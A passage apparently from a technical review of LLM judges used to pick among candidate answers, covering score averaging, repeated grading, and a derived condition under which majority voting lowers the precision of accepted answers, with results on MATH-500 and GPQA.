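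| GPT-4o | 67% | 65% | 66% | 75% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 62% | 68% | 76% | 76% |

Averaging helped GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 most when there was no rubric, where it turned GPT-4.1's three-point loss against a single attempt into a three-point gain. With a task rubric, the improvements were between zero and three points, with standard errors of one or two points. The averaged versions also used a scale of 20 letters instead of 10 numbers, so averaging may not be the only cause of the gains.

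LeVine and colleagues did not test averaging on Gemma, the model with the measured inversion, and published no curves for the averaged scores. Averaging would not help with an inversion if the grader is confident in the wrong score. If it puts almost all its probability on 8 for a faulty program, the average is still about 8.

### Grading the same candidate several times

Repeated grading can break ties when a model's probabilities are not available. Landesberg had a judge score each response five times and averaged the results. On 500 prompts, the share with a tie for the highest score fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Another version regraded the top two candidates only when their scores were close, and reached 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 gradings per prompt instead of 20. Landesberg did not measure a score-to-accuracy curve for either version.

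Repeated grading can also produce a majority vote on whether to accept a candidate. Iyengar derives when extra votes make accepted candidates less likely to be correct. Let T(k) be the chance that a majority of k verdicts accepts a correct candidate, and F(k) the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If p is the share of all candidates that are correct, the share of accepted candidates that are correct is:

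precision = pT(k) / [pT(k) + (1 − p)F(k)]

This is also the limit that accuracy approaches in large pools when the system submits a random accepted candidate. Moving from one verdict to k lowers precision exactly when:

F(k) / F(1) > T(k) / T(1)

Voting does harm if it increases the acceptance of wrong candidates by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. This can happen because a majority vote makes the more likely verdict on a candidate even more likely. In Iyengar's example, 40% of candidates are correct. Graders always accept 90% of the correct candidates and always reject the other 10%, so voting doesn't change how many correct candidates are accepted. Among wrong candidates, 60% are convincing enough that graders accept them three times in four, and graders accept the rest one time in 20.

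With one verdict, 47% of wrong candidates are accepted and precision is 56%. Precision falls to 54% with three verdicts and to 50% with very many, because every convincing wrong candidate then gets a majority. If every correct candidate had a 60% chance of acceptance on each verdict, a majority vote over very many verdicts would accept them all, and precision would rise from 46% with one verdict to 53%.

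Iyengar checked the condition with verdicts from eight LLM judges, choosing a judge at random for each vote. On MATH-500, going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a smaller factor of 1.026, so the condition for harm was met. The judges shared many mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight.

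Precision fell on 61% of the problems, but average precision barely changed, and the accuracy of the submitted answers changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On the GPQA science questions, the grader accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones when it used nine votes. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates per question and by the 4.8 points mentioned earlier with 64.

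Iyengar selected the answer with the highest score from Weaver, which combines several imperfect graders into a single score. This worked better than selecting by verdicts on MATH-500 but worse on GPQA. On MATH-500, the selected answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of candidates, compared with about 81% when selecting by the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, it was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when selecting by a single verdict per answer.

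The pooled MATH-500 acceptance rates show no inversion with either one vote or nine. An accept-or-reject verdict has only two possible scores, so the curve has an inversion only if the grader accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. Even so, voting lowered precision on most problems.
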